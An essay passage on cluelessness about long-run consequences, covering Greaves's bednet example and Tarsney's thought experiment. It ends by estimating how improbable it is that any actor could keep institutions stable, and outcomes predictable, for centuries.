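Lenman objects to the rule that two possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour either. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten possible colours. Greaves answers that this shows the rule has limits, but that it still works when every story about one action's effects has an equally plausible counterpart for the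 other action.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Suppose the direct benefit is one unit, and the population effect is either ten units of good or ten of harm. The expected total is +3 if the good effect has a 60% chance, and −1 if it has a 40% chance. If the evidence does not favour either figure, we cannot tell from it whether giving out bednets does good overall.

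*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Burch-Brown (2014) is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds in *Clues for Consequentialists* that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even when the results of a single action are unknowable.

Greater intelligence would help mainly with complex cluelessness. A perfect reasoner could work out how strongly the existing evidence supports each side of the population debate, though the answer might still be uncertain. But it could not foresee who would be born because of a small delay.

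Tarsney imagines someone with ordinary human powers who knows the true chance of every consequence of every action. This person could write a book of instructions for world leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Tarsney concludes that ignorance limits our influence on the far future more than weakness does. But writing the book would require facts that may be impossible to gather, so unlimited intelligence alone might not be enough.

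### What one actor would need

An actor who wanted to set an outcome centuries ahead could avoid much of this problem by correcting deviations as they arise. But for the institutions to have a 90% chance of lasting 500 years, their total risk of failure would have to stay below about 0.021% a year, or one failure in 4,700 years. If rivals, rebels, faulty AI and rulers who change their minds contribute equally to that risk, each can cause a failure only about once in 19,000 years on average.

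Several things would have to be true:

- The actor gains a lead that no rival can overturn, or a position that no rival can successfully attack.
- Its AI keeps pursuing the intended goal in circumstances that nobody foresaw.
- It can detect and stop every serious threat before the threat grows too large.
- Everyone with the power to change the system continues to support it, or nobody has that power.
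- The same outcome would not have come about without the actor.

The actor could test parts of such a system, but it could not confirm the total risk by watching it run. The system would have to run for about 14,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.021%.

Even if institutions could be fixed in place, only the protected features would become predictable. A country might keep the same constitution for a thousand years while its elections, discoveries and culture remained as hard to forecast as before. Making those predictable would require controlling much more of people's lives, which would give more people a reason to resist.
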